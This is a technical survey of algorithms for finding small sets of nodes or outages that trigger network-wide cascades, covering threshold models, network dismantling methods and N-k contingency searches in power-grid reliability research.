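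High thresholds also help by ruling out small trigger sets. Suppose every node needs more than half of its neighbours to be active before it activates, and none has more than Δ links. A set of s seeds then has at most Δs links to inactive nodes. When another node becomes active, more than half of its links already lead to active nodes, so the number of links between active and inactive nodes falls by at least one. The cascade can therefore add at most Δs nodes, so activating all n nodes takes at least n/(Δ + 1) seeds. If each of 1,000 nodes has three links and a threshold of 2, the smallest target set has at least 250 members. Feige and Kogan use the same count for thresholds of exactly half, where the number of such links can stay constant and the bound no longer holds. For example, a single seed activates every node on a ring where all thresholds are 1.

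The problem changes when an attacker can weaken a node without taking it over. In one version, the attacker can lower each node's threshold by any whole number and tries to minimise the total reduction. A node becomes active once its threshold reaches zero. If every node needs all of its neighbours to be active, finding the smallest set of whole nodes to seed is NP-hard, because two linked nodes can never activate unless at least one of them is a seed. Finding the smallest total reduction in the same case takes only polynomial time.

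For networks without special structure, exact methods improve only slightly on testing all 2ⁿ sets of nodes. Bliznets and Sagunov (2018), in *Solving Target Set Selection with Bounded Thresholds Faster than 2^n*, skip sets that cannot beat another. Suppose a node has a threshold of 2. Seeding two of its neighbours activates it without seeding the node itself, so the search can drop the other three ways of seeding two or more of these three nodes, leaving five of the eight possibilities. When no threshold exceeds 2, the number of cases grows roughly as 1.903ⁿ. For 100 nodes, this is about 140 times fewer than 2ⁿ, but still more than 10²⁷. With thresholds up to 3, the method eliminates only about half the cases at 100 nodes. Bliznets and Sagunov did not know whether any algorithm beats 2ⁿ when thresholds are unrestricted.

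In practice, people therefore use heuristics. *A Census-Based Genetic Algorithm for Target Set Selection Problem in Social Networks* (2024) produces better seed sets from earlier ones. *Control of Complex Social Systems via Committed Minorities and Opinion Broadcast* (2026) moves randomly among sets that meet the goal, checks each node removal by computing its effect, and keeps the smallest set found. Neither method can show that no smaller set would work.

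### Watts's cascade condition

The hardness proofs rely on networks built to behave like circuits, and typical networks may be much simpler. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) asked when a single randomly chosen seed can activate a sizeable fraction of a very large random network. Each threshold in his model is a fraction of a node's neighbours rather than a count. A node with a threshold of 0.18 becomes active if one of its five neighbours is active (20%), but not if only one of six is (16.7%).

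Watts calls a node vulnerable if one active neighbour is enough to tip it. In a large, sparse random network, a single seed's neighbours rarely share another active neighbour at first, so the cascade can start only through vulnerable nodes. Let p_k be the share of nodes with k links, z the average number of links, and ρ_k the probability that a node with k links is vulnerable. A link chosen at random leads to a node with k links with probability k × p_k/z, since better-connected nodes are at the end of more links. If that node is vulnerable, it can pass the cascade on through its other k − 1 links. The cascade can keep growing if each link leads to more than one further link on average, which gives the condition

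Σ k(k − 1) × ρ_k × p_k > z.

More links give a cascade more ways to spread, but they also make each node harder to tip. Large cascades are therefore possible only when the average number of links per node is within a certain range. If all thresholds are 0.18 and links are placed at random, the formula gives a range of about 1.02 to 5.76. Below this range the network falls into small pieces, and above it most nodes have too many neighbours for a single one to tip them. Watts simulated networks of 10,000 nodes and found limits close to the predicted ones, although the upper limit differed somewhat.

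Near the upper limit, a network's past stability is weak evidence that it is safe. In one set of 1,000 trials, with an average of 6.14 links per node, nearly every seed had almost no effect, but one took down the whole network. Once the vulnerable nodes had failed, the others had several failed neighbours and failed too.

Better-connected seeds are more likely to start a large cascade. If the largest connected group of vulnerable nodes contains a share S of all nodes, a seed with k links connects to that group with probability 1 − (1 − S)ᵏ. For S = 1%, this is about 4% with four links and 39% with 50. The advantage is small when nodes have similar numbers of links, as in Watts's denser random networks.

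The condition covers only very small seed sets, so a network outside the window isn't necessarily safe from larger sets. The complete network of 100 nodes has no vulnerable nodes, yet any two seeds make the whole network fail.

### How many seeds random networks need

Research on bootstrap percolation covers larger seed sets. In this model, every node has the same threshold r, and mathematicians call a seed set "contagious" if it activates the whole network. The usual test case is a random network in which every pair of nodes is linked with the same probability.

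With randomly chosen seeds and a threshold of 2, the number of seeds needed to start a network-wide cascade is close to n/(2d²), where n is the number of nodes and d is the average number of links per node. A network of a million nodes with an average of 20 links each needs about 1,250 seeds, or 0.125% of the nodes. In the large-network limit, 10% more seeds would activate almost every node, while 10% fewer would typically leave no more than 5,000 nodes active.

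Choosing the seeds carefully reduces the number further. Feige, Krivelevich and Reichman (2016), in *Contagious Sets in Random Graphs*, proved that the smallest contagious set for a threshold of 2 grows in proportion to n/(d² log d). They start with some active nodes and find connected groups of nodes that each already have one active neighbour. A single seed inside such a group activates all of it, because each node needs only one more active neighbour. They keep seeding the largest groups until the cascade can continue by itself.

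This method takes polynomial time and typically comes within a constant factor of the minimum, a guarantee that the hardness results rule out for arbitrary networks. But the constants are loose. The method has been proven to need at most 13n/(d² log₂ d) seeds, and this bound beats random seeding only when nodes have more than about 67 million links on average. The theorem therefore describes how the minimum grows but doesn't establish how many seeds careful selection would save in a realistic network.

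In denser random networks, two seeds can be enough to activate every node. *Thresholds for contagious sets in random graphs* (2016) shows that this becomes possible abruptly as links become more common, and *Large deviations for subcritical bootstrap percolation on the random graph* (2017) gives the formula for the critical density. For a million nodes with a threshold of 2, that density is about 135 links per node. Below it, any two seeds activate at most on the order of log n nodes, where n is the number of nodes in the network. Just above it, some pair activates the entire network, although random seeding would still need about 28 seeds. Almost any pair works only at densities well above 1,000 links per node.

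The arrangement of links matters as much as their number. If a million nodes form separate complete groups of 21, each node again has 20 links, but every group needs two seeds of its own. The minimum is about 95,000 seeds, compared with at most about 1,250 when links are random. By contrast, *Minimum degree conditions for small percolating sets in bootstrap percolation* (2017) proves that in any large enough network where every node is linked to slightly more than half of the others, some set of three seeds is contagious for a threshold of 3, however the links are arranged.

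Guggiola and Semerjian studied random networks in which every node has the same number of links. They used message-passing methods from statistical physics, which repeatedly update estimates along each link until the estimates stop changing. These methods can estimate the smallest number of initial failures that starts a network-wide cascade in typical networks, but they don't prove the minimum for any particular network.

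Proving that a small set exists doesn't identify its members. At 140 links per node, a random network of a million nodes probably contains a pair that activates the whole network, but there are about 500 billion pairs to check.

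## Targeted attacks that break a network apart

Network dismantling is the search for the fewest nodes whose removal leaves no large connected component (a group of nodes that can all reach one another). The removals alone must break up the network, without any failure spreading afterwards. A network can therefore take many removals to dismantle even if very few seeds can start a cascade in it. In a complete network of 100 nodes with a threshold of 2, any two seeds activate every node, but leaving no component larger than ten nodes requires removing 90.

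Removing another node never enlarges the largest component, so the damage is monotone, but it isn't submodular. Removing one node from a ring of 100 shrinks the largest component by 1, leaving a chain of 99. Removing the node opposite then shrinks it by 50, leaving two chains of 49. Greedy selection therefore has no 63% guarantee here. Braunstein, Dall'Asta and colleagues proved in *Network dismantling* (2016) that deciding whether a given number of removals is enough to dismantle a network is NP-complete. In the strictest version, no two remaining nodes may be linked, so the removed set must include at least one end of every link. This is the vertex cover problem, which is known to be NP-complete.

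### Random loss and deliberate attack

*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared random failures with attacks on the best-connected nodes. It used two model networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. The first had links placed at random, so most nodes had about four links. The second was scale-free, with a few hubs and many nodes with only one or two more links than the minimum.

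Removing a random 5% of the nodes from the scale-free network did not change the average distance between the remaining nodes, because a random choice rarely hits a hub. Removing the best-connected 5% doubled that distance. When the best-connected nodes were removed first, the scale-free network broke into small, disconnected pieces after losing about 18% of its nodes, compared with about 28% for the random network.

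Real networks were more fragile. A map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes broke up after the attack removed about 3% of them, or roughly 190, and a sample of 325,729 web pages broke up after losing 6.7%. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a later review, reports a similar contrast in food webs. Theory predicts that they would fragment only after losing about 95% of their species at random, but removing the best-connected species first fragmented them at about 20%. All these attacks removed the best-connected nodes first, and a better way of choosing targets might need fewer removals.

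### Ranking the nodes

The simplest attack removes nodes in order of degree, which is their number of links, highest first. The ranking soon becomes outdated, because each removal takes a link from every neighbour. An adaptive attack recalculates the degrees after each removal.

Betweenness counts the shortest paths that pass through a node. It can identify a node that has few links but connects two large groups. Recalculation matters even more here, because removing such a node shifts its paths to other nodes.

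*NetBreaker* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 methods on 185 networks, counting the nodes each method removed before the largest component held at most 10% of the original nodes. Recalculating scores as nodes were removed lowered the median share removed from 20.0% to 16.1% for degree, and from 23.4% to 10.3% for betweenness. But recalculated betweenness finished on only 67% of the networks and on none with more than 100,000 nodes, so its median leaves out the largest ones.

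Collective Influence also takes account of a node's surroundings. Morone and Makse (2015), in *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation*, defined the score of node i as

CI(i) = (kᵢ − 1) × Σ (kⱼ − 1),

where kᵢ is the node's degree and the sum covers all nodes j exactly ℓ steps away. The algorithm removes the node with the highest score, updates the degrees and scores, and repeats until no large component is left. With ℓ = 1, a hub with 20 neighbours that have two links each scores 19 × 20 × 1 = 380. A node with only four neighbours scores 3 × 4 × 49 = 588 if each of them has 50 links, so the algorithm removes it before the hub.

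The score comes from a theory of random networks with few short cycles (closed loops of links). Morone and Makse showed that a large component can be eliminated by reducing a particular eigenvalue, a number computed from the network's links, to 1 or below. This eigenvalue is 0 for a tree, 1 for a network with a single cycle and higher for networks with many cycles. The best attack therefore destroys cycles, and the score estimates how much each removal would contribute to this. In a network of 14 million Mexican phone users, Collective Influence needed about half a million fewer removals than adaptive degree. Morone and Makse treated the removed people as vaccinated, since choosing whom to immunize is the same problem with a different aim.

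They also argued that poorly connected nodes surrounded by hubs are crucial influencers. Braunstein and colleagues tested this on a random network with an average of six links per node. When they prevented their algorithm from removing any node with four or fewer links, breaking the network apart took only about 50 more removals, an increase of 0.2%. Other nodes could therefore almost entirely replace the poorly connected ones.

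### Removing the cycles first

Breaking up a tree requires removing few nodes, because every tree has a node whose removal leaves no piece larger than half the tree. Reducing a tree of N nodes to pieces of at most C nodes takes no more than N/(C + 1) removals. For a million nodes and pieces of at most 1,000, this is at most 999 removals, or about 0.1% of the nodes. Nearly all the removals needed to dismantle a random network are therefore needed to break its cycles.

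Braunstein and colleagues built a three-stage method, Min-Sum, on this fact. The first stage looks for the fewest nodes whose removal leaves no cycles. It uses message passing, as Guggiola and Semerjian did, to estimate how removing different nodes would affect the total number of removals needed. The second stage repeatedly splits the largest remaining tree. The third stage puts back removed nodes whose return doesn't make any component too large. This stage matters in networks with many short cycles, since a triangle inside a small component doesn't need to be broken.

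On a random network of 78,125 nodes with an average of 3.5 links each, Min-Sum had to remove 17.8% of the nodes to leave no component larger than 1,000 nodes, while Collective Influence had to remove 20.6%. Braunstein and colleagues used methods from statistical physics to estimate the minimum at about 17.5%. Morone and Makse's earlier estimate of about 19.3% for such networks was evidently too high.

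Min-Sum's advantage is smaller on real networks when both methods use the third stage. Min-Sum dismantled a Twitter network of 532,000 nodes by removing 3.4% of them, compared with 5.6% for Collective Influence alone. The third stage, which puts nodes back, reduced the Collective Influence set by 32%, to about 3.8%. On a YouTube network of 1.13 million nodes, Collective Influence removed fewer nodes than Min-Sum without the third stage (5.12% against 5.67%) and slightly more with it (4.03% against 3.97%).

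Min-Sum also has trouble with highly clustered networks, which have many short cycles. On one such network of 10,000 nodes, simulated annealing did about 30% better than any other method. It makes random changes to the whole set and mostly keeps the improvements, but it becomes too slow on large networks.

The nodes in a good dismantling set work in combination. Braunstein and colleagues ran the first stage 1,000 times on the random network of 78,125 nodes, breaking ties differently each time. The resulting sets differed in size by no more than 40 nodes, yet two of them shared only 82% of their members on average. When the researchers removed the nodes that appeared most often across all the sets, they had to remove 20.1% of the network to break it apart, rather than 17.8%. A list of the most critical nodes can therefore be a worse target than any of the sets it came from.

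### Learned methods

Since about 2020, researchers have trained neural networks to choose which nodes to remove. GDM is trained on small networks with known optimal solutions, and FINDER is trained by reinforcement learning on artificial networks. MIND, introduced in *Learning Network Dismantling Without Handcrafted Inputs* (2025), also uses reinforcement learning but isn't given node statistics such as degree.

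Yang and colleagues' benchmark compares these methods with older ones. CoreHD, one of the simplest, repeatedly removes the node with the most links from the part of the network that still contains cycles, then breaks up the remaining trees and puts some of the removed nodes back. BPD also removes cycles first, but chooses which nodes to remove by passing probabilities along the links.

| Method | Median share of nodes removed | Networks completed |
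|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 77.3% | 100% |
| Adaptive degree | 16.1% | 100% |
| Collective Influence | 13.7% | 95.1% |
| Min-Sum | 10.9% | 96.8% |
| CoreHD | 10.7% | 100% |
| BPD | 10.7% | 98.4% |
| FINDER (learned) | 15.3% | 100% |
| MIND (learned) | 14.7% | 85.4% |
| GDM with nodes put back (learned) | 12.2% | 90.3% |
| Stable-AGDM with nodes put back (learned, 2026) | 11.4% | 90.8% |

Each median covers only the networks that the method completed, so small differences mean little. When Yang and colleagues ranked the methods on every network and counted failures as last place, BPD, CoreHD and Min-Sum ranked above all the learned methods. CoreHD and BPD typically took less than two seconds. Much of the best learned result comes from putting nodes back, since Stable-AGDM needed 19.5% without that step. A method that uses a language model to write scoring programs also needed 19.5%, took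 a median of 78 minutes and finished on just over half of the networks.

MIND's developers reported much better results, with Min-Sum scoring 14% to 76% worse than MIND on each of 15 biological and social networks. The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement. MIND is trained to keep the largest component small throughout the attack, whereas the table counts only the removals needed to reach the target. When Yang and colleagues measured how much of the network stayed connected during the attack, MIND and Min-Sum scored almost the same.

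### Dismantling as a threshold cascade

Removing all cycles is a special case of target set selection. To check whether any cycle remains, one can delete every node with at most one remaining link and repeat until no such node is left. The whole network disappears only if it has no cycles.

Treating deleted nodes as active turns this check into a cascade in which a node with k links activates once at least k − 1 of its neighbours are active. A set of nodes is therefore a trigger set for these thresholds exactly when removing it destroys every cycle. On a ring, for example, every node has two links and a threshold of 1, so one seed activates the whole ring. Removing one node likewise leaves a chain without cycles.

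In large random networks where the number of links per node doesn't vary too widely, short cycles are rare, and Braunstein and colleagues argue that dismantling takes the same share of nodes as removing all cycles. If so, a good dismantling method also finds small trigger sets when each node with k links has a threshold of k − 1. If every node has three links, every threshold is 2, which is the easy case in Feige and Kogan's work. Morone, Min and colleagues (2016) reported in *Collective Influence Algorithm to find influencers via optimal percolation* that a slower variant of their method reaches the known optimum on random networks of this kind.

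The link doesn't extend to most thresholds. It requires a node with ten links to keep working until nine neighbours have failed, and many real units fail much sooner. When nodes with k links have thresholds from 2 to k − 2, a small change in the seed set can abruptly change the size of the cascade. Morone and Makse's theory no longer applies there, though they suggested that Collective Influence might still find good seeds.

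### Overload after the loss of a hub

Motter and Lai's overload model combines dismantling with a cascade. One unit of traffic travels between every pair of nodes along the shortest path, and a node's load is the number of these paths that pass through it. Each node's capacity is (1 + α) × L, where L is its load before any failure and the tolerance α is its spare capacity as a fraction of L. After a node fails, traffic takes the shortest paths that remain. Any node whose new load exceeds its capacity also fails, and the calculation repeats until no node is overloaded.

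Suppose 100 shortest paths between two halves of a network cross a hub, and a back-up node on a longer route carries 20 other paths. With α = 0.5, the back-up node can carry 30 paths. If the hub fails and its 100 paths move to the back-up node, that node also fails and the two halves become disconnected.

In *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, Motter and Lai simulated scale-free networks of about 5,000 nodes. When each node had 20% spare capacity, removing a single high-load node shut down or disconnected more than 3,000 others on average. Even when every node could carry twice its normal load, the largest component shrank by more than 20%. Networks in which every node had three links had no such cascades, even with only 5% spare capacity.

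An attacker can also remove many nodes at once. *Network Overload due to Massive Attacks* (2018) found a critical attack size in the same model. Most of the network survives an attack below this size, but a larger one destroys it. At the critical size, losing one more node can overload others and start a cascade that destroys the network.

In Motter and Lai's simulations on an Internet map of 6,474 nodes, the best-connected nodes were largely the best triggers of cascades. Removing a single node with a very high degree or load did far more damage than removing one at random, and could disconnect more than 20% of the network for tolerances up to 0.4. Albert and colleagues, whose model had no overloads, had to remove about 190 nodes to break up a similar map.

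The rule fails on the power grid of the western United States, modelled with 4,941 nodes. Removing a high-load node reduced the largest component to less than half its size, even with α = 1, but removing the best-connected nodes one at a time started no large cascades. Nodes in this grid differ little in their number of links but greatly in their load. A substation with few lines can carry many shortest paths if it lies between two regions. Motter and Lai averaged over only five removals for each type of attack, so some well-connected node might still start a large cascade. They also measured load by counting shortest paths, whereas real current divides among all available routes, as it does in power-flow models.

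## Searching for dangerous combinations of outages in power grids

Grid operators plan around the N-1 rule, which requires a grid of N components to keep running within its limits after any one line, transformer or generator fails. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation requires operators to meet this rule (Kaplunovich and Turitsyn, 2013, *Fast selection of N-2 contingencies for online security assessment*). If no single outage can start a cascade, the minimum trigger set has at least two members.

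Planners and operators must now consider multiple outages as well as single ones, but Clarfeld and colleagues point out that it isn't yet clear how to estimate the risk. A model of the Polish grid with 3,269 lines has 5.34 million possible pairs of line outages. The pairs also need to be checked more than once, because which ones are dangerous depends on the state of the grid. *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies* notes that renewable output can change within an hour, and that an outage which is harmless under light load may be critical under stress. The N-1 rule, which covers single outages, therefore remains the main operating standard, and operators rarely check larger combinations exhaustively.

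### How flow shifts after an outage

Most searches calculate how power divides among the available routes with the DC approximation, a simplified model in which the flow on a line is proportional to the difference in voltage angle between its two ends. The equations are linear, so the extra flow that an outage pushes onto another line is a fixed fraction of what the failed line carried. Engineers call this fraction a line outage distribution factor. If line x carried f_x before it failed, and the flow on line y changes from f_y to f′_y, the factor is

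L_yx = (f′_y − f_y) / f_x.

Suppose three identical lines x, y and z connect two cities and carry 100 megawatts (MW) each. If x fails, half of its flow moves to each of the others, so both factors are 0.5 and z carries 150 MW. The same happens to z if y fails instead. Adding these two effects would suggest that z carries 200 MW after both outages, but z is then the only line left and has to carry all 300. The sum leaves out the flow that x and y would each have passed to the other. Turitsyn and Kaplunovich (2012), in *Fast Algorithm for N-2 Contingency Problem*, give a formula that includes it:

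f′_z − f_z = [L_zx(f_x + L_xy f_y) + L_zy(f_y + L_yx f_x)] / (1 − L_xy L_yx).

In the example, this is (0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 150)/0.75, or 200 MW of additional flow on z. If z can carry 250 MW, either outage alone leaves it within its limit, but both together overload it. The formula needs only the factors for single outages, which operators already calculate for the N-1 check. It can't be used when the two outages cut off part of the grid, because the denominator is then zero. Turitsyn and Kaplunovich leave such pairs out, since the result depends on how the operator rebalances supply and demand.

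### Ruling out safe pairs

Even with this formula, checking every pair of outages against every remaining line takes billions of comparisons on the Polish model. Turitsyn and Kaplunovich avoid most of them by rewriting the condition for an overload on line z as

A_xy B_xz + A_yx B_yz > 1.

Here B_xz is the fraction of z's spare capacity that the loss of x alone would use, and A_xy is the factor by which this effect grows if y is lost too. In the three-line example, z has 150 MW of spare capacity, so each outage alone uses a third of it. Each A is 2, so the total is 4/3 and z overloads.

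The algorithm finds the largest value of B for each failed line, which is the worst effect of losing that line on any other line. It then puts these largest values into the condition. If the total is still at most 1, the pair can't overload any line, so a single comparison clears it. Similar bounds rule out combinations of a failed line and a monitored line that can't be part of any overload. Removing them lowers some of the largest values, so the next round can clear more pairs.

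The researchers first set aside 27 single outages that already caused overloads in the Polish model. The algorithm's first round then reduced 5,341,546 pairs of outages to 17,928, and the second reduced them to 6,128. Further rounds reduced the number to 5,750, where it stopped falling. An exhaustive check found 524 pairs that overload a line, all of which the algorithm had kept. The method works well because most pairs of lines are far apart and barely affect each other.

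Kaplunovich and Turitsyn extended the method to generators. Of 20,706 generator pairs, 114 remained after two rounds, and 89 of these were dangerous. The list grows when the grid is under stress. With 10% more load, one round left 6,270 candidates, of which 5,492 were dangerous. Most of them overloaded the same line, which was already close to its limit. Once the researchers treated that line separately, only 29 candidates were left for the rest of the grid.

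The guarantee that no dangerous pair is missed holds only for the DC approximation. The method also covers only pairs, and Kaplunovich and Turitsyn did not know whether a version for larger sets could avoid exponential growth with k. A pair counts as "dangerous" if it overloads a line, which may or may not start a cascade, so an engineer would still have to simulate what happens after each overload. For the same reason, the 524 pairs are not the same kind of set as the 540 blackout-causing pairs that Clarfeld and colleagues used, which also come from a different version of the Polish model.

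### The worst attack an operator can't prevent

An optimization method can search for the worst combination without listing every combination. It treats the problem as a game in which an attacker disables k lines and an operator then responds, disconnecting as little demand as possible. The attacker can represent a saboteur or bad luck. Salmerón, Wood and Baldick formulated an early version for power grids in 2004, and Bienstock and Verma use the same game. *Vulnerability Analysis of Power Systems* (2015) describes one form for the budget question and another for the covering question.

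Chio, Sundar and colleagues (2026), in *A Decoupled Approach for Modeling N-k Interdiction with Induced Failures*, write the budget form as

maximise D(x) over all sets x of k lines,

where D(x) is the least load the operator has to shed after the lines in x fail. The operator chooses how much each generator produces and how much demand to disconnect at each bus. No line or generator may exceed its limit, and the power entering each bus must equal the power leaving it. The flows must also obey the DC equations, so the operator can't send power along a chosen route. It can only change where power enters and leaves the grid.

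The solution method alternates between the two players. It starts with an attack on k random lines and calculates the operator's best response. Suppose the operator has to shed 100 MW. The algorithm then assumes that no attack can cause a loss greater than 100 MW plus the flows on any surviving lines it targets, so also attacking a line that carries 40 MW would add at most 40 MW. The attacker next picks the k lines with the highest possible loss under all the limits found so far, and the operator responds again. The search ends when the largest loss found is within a set tolerance of the highest loss that the limits still allow (1% in Chio and colleagues' tests). It never has to try attacks whose limit is below the largest loss already found.

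These limits can be wrong. If losing one line overloads another by 10 MW, the operator may have to disconnect far more than 10 MW of demand, because each megawatt disconnected reduces the flow on the overloaded line by only a fraction of a megawatt. Chio and colleagues call this version heuristic and mention an exact one that converges more slowly.

Other versions change the physics or the attacker. *Exact and Heuristic Approaches for the Stochastic N-k Interdiction in Power Grids* (2024) explains that the full equations for alternating current (AC) are too difficult to optimize directly, so researchers use the DC approximation or relax the AC equations. Pinar and co-authors approximated the problem as cutting lines to reduce how much flow a network can carry. *Credible Interdiction for Transmission Systems* (Sundar, Misra and colleagues, 2019) limits the attacker to lines near a chosen bus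 or to components that are connected to each other, which is closer to what a storm or a physical attack would do. Some models add a third level, in which a planner first decides which components to protect.

The basic model also gives the operator time to act before anything else fails. In a real grid, automatic protection can disconnect overloaded lines first. Chio and colleagues added this step to the model, so that after the attack, generators adjust automatically, every line above its limit disconnects, and then the operator responds. They tested the model on 18 grids with 14 to 4,661 buses. On average, the worst attacks it found caused 60.8% more load shedding than those in the basic model, and 135.6% more when the grids were heavily loaded. At normal load, the difference was 161.5% for single outages and 24.6% for attacks on eight lines. Single outages may have done so much damage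 because the grids started from an ordinary optimal dispatch that didn't enforce the N-1 rule.

Calculating the automatic disconnections inside the operator's optimization made the search slow, averaging 930 milliseconds per bus for eight lines at normal load. Chio and colleagues instead ran this step as a separate program, which took 123 milliseconds per bus, compared with 93 for the basic model. A more detailed simulator can replace the program. The version they describe disconnects overloaded lines only once, so it leaves out the later rounds of a long cascade.

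### Random Chemistry

Random Chemistry begins with a large set of outages that causes a blackout and shrinks it. Stuart Kauffman proposed the idea for a hypothetical search for molecules that catalyse one another's production, and Eppstein and Hines adapted it to power grids in 2012. Rezaei, Hines and Eppstein (2014), in *Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry*, used these steps on a Polish model with 2,896 lines and transformers:

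1. Pick 80 components at random and simulate losing them all at once. Repeat until a set causes a blackout, defined as the loss of at least 5% of the load.
2. Test random subsets of 40 of these components until one causes a blackout.
3. Shrink that subset in the same way to 20, 14, 10, 7 and finally 5 components. If 20 subsets of any size fail to cause a blackout, start again with a new set of 80.
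4. Test every pair among the last five, then every triple, then every group of four, and stop at the first blackout. If none occurs, all five are needed.

The last step takes at most 10 + 10 + 5 = 25 simulations, because the N-1 rule already excludes single outages. It always ends with a minimal trigger set, since the search has tested all smaller combinations of the same components by then.

The first step usually takes few tries. The Polish model has 540 dangerous pairs and an estimated 64,000 minimal triples, so a random set of 80 components contains, on average, about 0.4 dangerous pairs and 1.3 minimal triples. A random set of five components almost never contains either.

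The gradual shrinking keeps the number of tests low. The following table shows the probability that a random subset keeps all members of one particular trigger set:

| Reduction | Keeps a given pair | Keeps a given triple |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 40 | 25% | 12% |
| 40 to 20 | 24% | 12% |
| 20 to 14 | 48% | 32% |
| 14 to 10 | 49% | 33% |
| 10 to 7 | 47% | 29% |
| 7 to 5 | 48% | 29% |

If a set of 80 components contains a single dangerous pair, shrinking it to five in stages takes about 17 tests on average, or about 30 for a triple. Going straight from 80 to 5 would take about 316 tests for a pair and more than 8,000 for a triple. In practice, Rezaei and colleagues needed about 47 simulations for each trigger set they found, including runs that failed.

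Buzas and Warrington (2013), in *Optimized Random Chemistry*, worked out the best guess sizes for a simplified game in which a player has to find k hidden items among n. Each guess is a set of more than k items, and the player learns only whether it contains all the hidden ones. The best sizes give each guess about a 37% (1/e) chance of success. Finding five items among 100 then takes about 50 guesses on average, although there are more than 75 million possible sets of five.

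Rezaei and colleagues compared Random Chemistry with Monte Carlo sampling, which draws outages at random according to their probabilities and spends most of its time simulating harmless ones. They used both methods to estimate the risk of large blackouts, measured as the expected load lost. After a million simulations, the 95% confidence interval was 44.5 to 62.8 kilowatts for Monte Carlo and 50.1 to 50.4 kilowatts for Random Chemistry. Even after 20 million simulations, the Monte Carlo interval was much wider than the Random Chemistry interval after one million. Overall, Random Chemistry was at least a hundred times faster.

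Random Chemistry found all 540 dangerous pairs, a number that an exhaustive search confirmed, and 38,212 minimal triples. Monte Carlo found 440 of the pairs and only 41 minimal triples. The number of trigger sets still missing can be estimated from how often new runs return sets that earlier runs had already found. For the pairs, three separate series of runs all led to the correct total of 540.

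The collection shows which components matter most. Halving the outage probability of three lines reduced the estimated risk by 33%. These results depend on a simulator that uses the DC approximation and disconnects lines sooner the more overloaded they are. The simulator leaves out voltage collapse, instability and hidden faults in protection equipment, so the collection may be missing some real trigger sets.

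### Generating severe outages with neural networks

Researchers have recently trained neural networks to propose dangerous combinations of outages. *A Diffusion-based Generative Machine Learning Paradigm for Dynamic Contingency Screening* (2025) uses a diffusion model to generate the worst outages directly instead of selecting them from a list. Diffusion models, best known for producing images, learn to turn random noise into realistic examples.

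*Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies* takes a similar approach but adapts its proposals to the current state of the grid. A neural network first learns to score outages from simulations of the intact grid and of single outages. It then scores many random combinations, and full AC simulations check the ones it rates most severe. A diffusion model learns from these examples. During grid operation, this model proposes a short list of combinations for the current state, and the operator runs an AC simulation of each.

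On a test grid with 118 buses, the method proposed 200 combinations of outages for each grid state. Their average severity was about 310, compared with 130 for random combinations. On a 39-bus grid, the method took about half a second for sets of six outages, while testing every such set took more than three hours.

The operator can also choose how many proposals to check. If each proposal has a probability p of being severe, the chance that B independent proposals include no severe one is (1 − p)ᴮ. With p = 0.1, checking 44 proposals reduces this chance to 1%. The operator will then probably find at least one severe combination, but may still miss many others. The estimate of p also comes from earlier test conditions, so it may be wrong for an unusual grid state.

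The severity score measures changes in line flows and voltages immediately after the outages, not the size of a cascade. The largest grid tested had 118 buses, whereas the Polish models have more than 2,000. These results therefore don't yet show that the method can find trigger sets in a national grid.

### When an extra outage shrinks a blackout

Random Chemistry works best if cascades are monotone, meaning that an extra outage never reduces the damage. Buzas and Warrington's guessing game has this property by definition, but power grids don't always have it.

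Rezaei and colleagues tested this by adding each remaining component in the Polish model, one at a time, to each dangerous pair. In about a tenth of the triples, the blackout was at least 1.9% smaller than the one the pair caused alone, and in another tenth it was at least 0.9% larger. Where the blackout shrank, the extra outage may have relieved other lines, as in the defence Motter proposed.

Such small changes matter when a blackout is close to the level that counts as system-wide failure. Suppose a pair of outages sheds 5.05% of the load and a third outage makes the blackout 1.9% smaller. The three together shed 4.95%, which is below the 5% level, so the pair is a trigger set but the triple that contains it is not.

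In power grids, showing that a large set of outages is harmless therefore doesn't show that the smaller sets within it are harmless. Random Chemistry can also miss trigger sets, because it may discard a subset in which other outages offset a dangerous pair. The sets it reports are correct for the simulator, since each has caused a blackout in a simulation and the final step tests all its smaller combinations. It still found every dangerous pair in the Polish model, but nobody has checked the triples exhaustively.

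The attacker–operator algorithm, too, may rule out an attack that is more damaging than any it has found, because its limits assume that repairing a line can't increase the loss. Turitsyn and Kaplunovich's pruning avoids this problem because it evaluates each pair separately, without using results from larger sets.

Rezaei and colleagues assumed that adding outages to a dangerous pair leaves the blackout the same size. This assumption had a small effect on their risk estimates, making the estimate for triples 2.5% too high and the estimate for total risk 0.6% too high.

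### The lines that fail during cascades

The searches described so far look for the outages that start a cascade. In *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids*, Yang, Nishikawa and Motter (2017) instead asked which lines fail once a cascade has started. They used 46 snapshots of the power network of the United States and southern Canada from 2008 to 2013, covering different seasons and levels of demand. The network has more than 100,000 lines in three separate grids.

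Each simulation removed three lines at random and recalculated the flows. Lines with too much flow heated up, and the first to overheat failed. The simulation recalculated the flows after each failure and continued until no more lines overheated. In one example, three initial outages led to 254 failures.

Yang and colleagues distinguished primary failures, in which a line overheats, from secondary failures, in which a line loses power as a result of primary failures. Secondary failures were almost four times as common. To combine the snapshots, the researchers counted all parallel lines between the same two places as one link. Only 10.8% of links ever had a primary failure, and 2.16% of links accounted for about 85% of these failures.

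The vulnerable set of a snapshot consists of the lines that overheat in more than one in 2,000 simulated events, with 95% confidence. In Texas it contained 48 of 7,637 lines on average, or about 0.6%. In the western grid it contained 81 of 20,397, or 0.4%. The vulnerable sets of different snapshots overlapped far more than they would by chance, although few lines were vulnerable in every snapshot.

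These 48 lines are the most likely to fail after other lines have failed. They are not a trigger set, since the cascade may start somewhere else. In the three-line example, losing x and y overloads z, so x and y are the triggers and z is the vulnerable line. A line can be both if its loss also helps start other cascades.

Vulnerable lines are much easier to find than triggers because every simulation gives information about every line. In *Vulnerability and co-susceptibility determine the size of network cascades* (2017), the same three researchers ran 5,000 simulations for each of 24 snapshots of the Texas grid, enough to estimate how often lines fail and to identify groups that tend to fail together. But the grid has about 74 billion possible sets of three initial outages, so 5,000 simulations test almost none of them.

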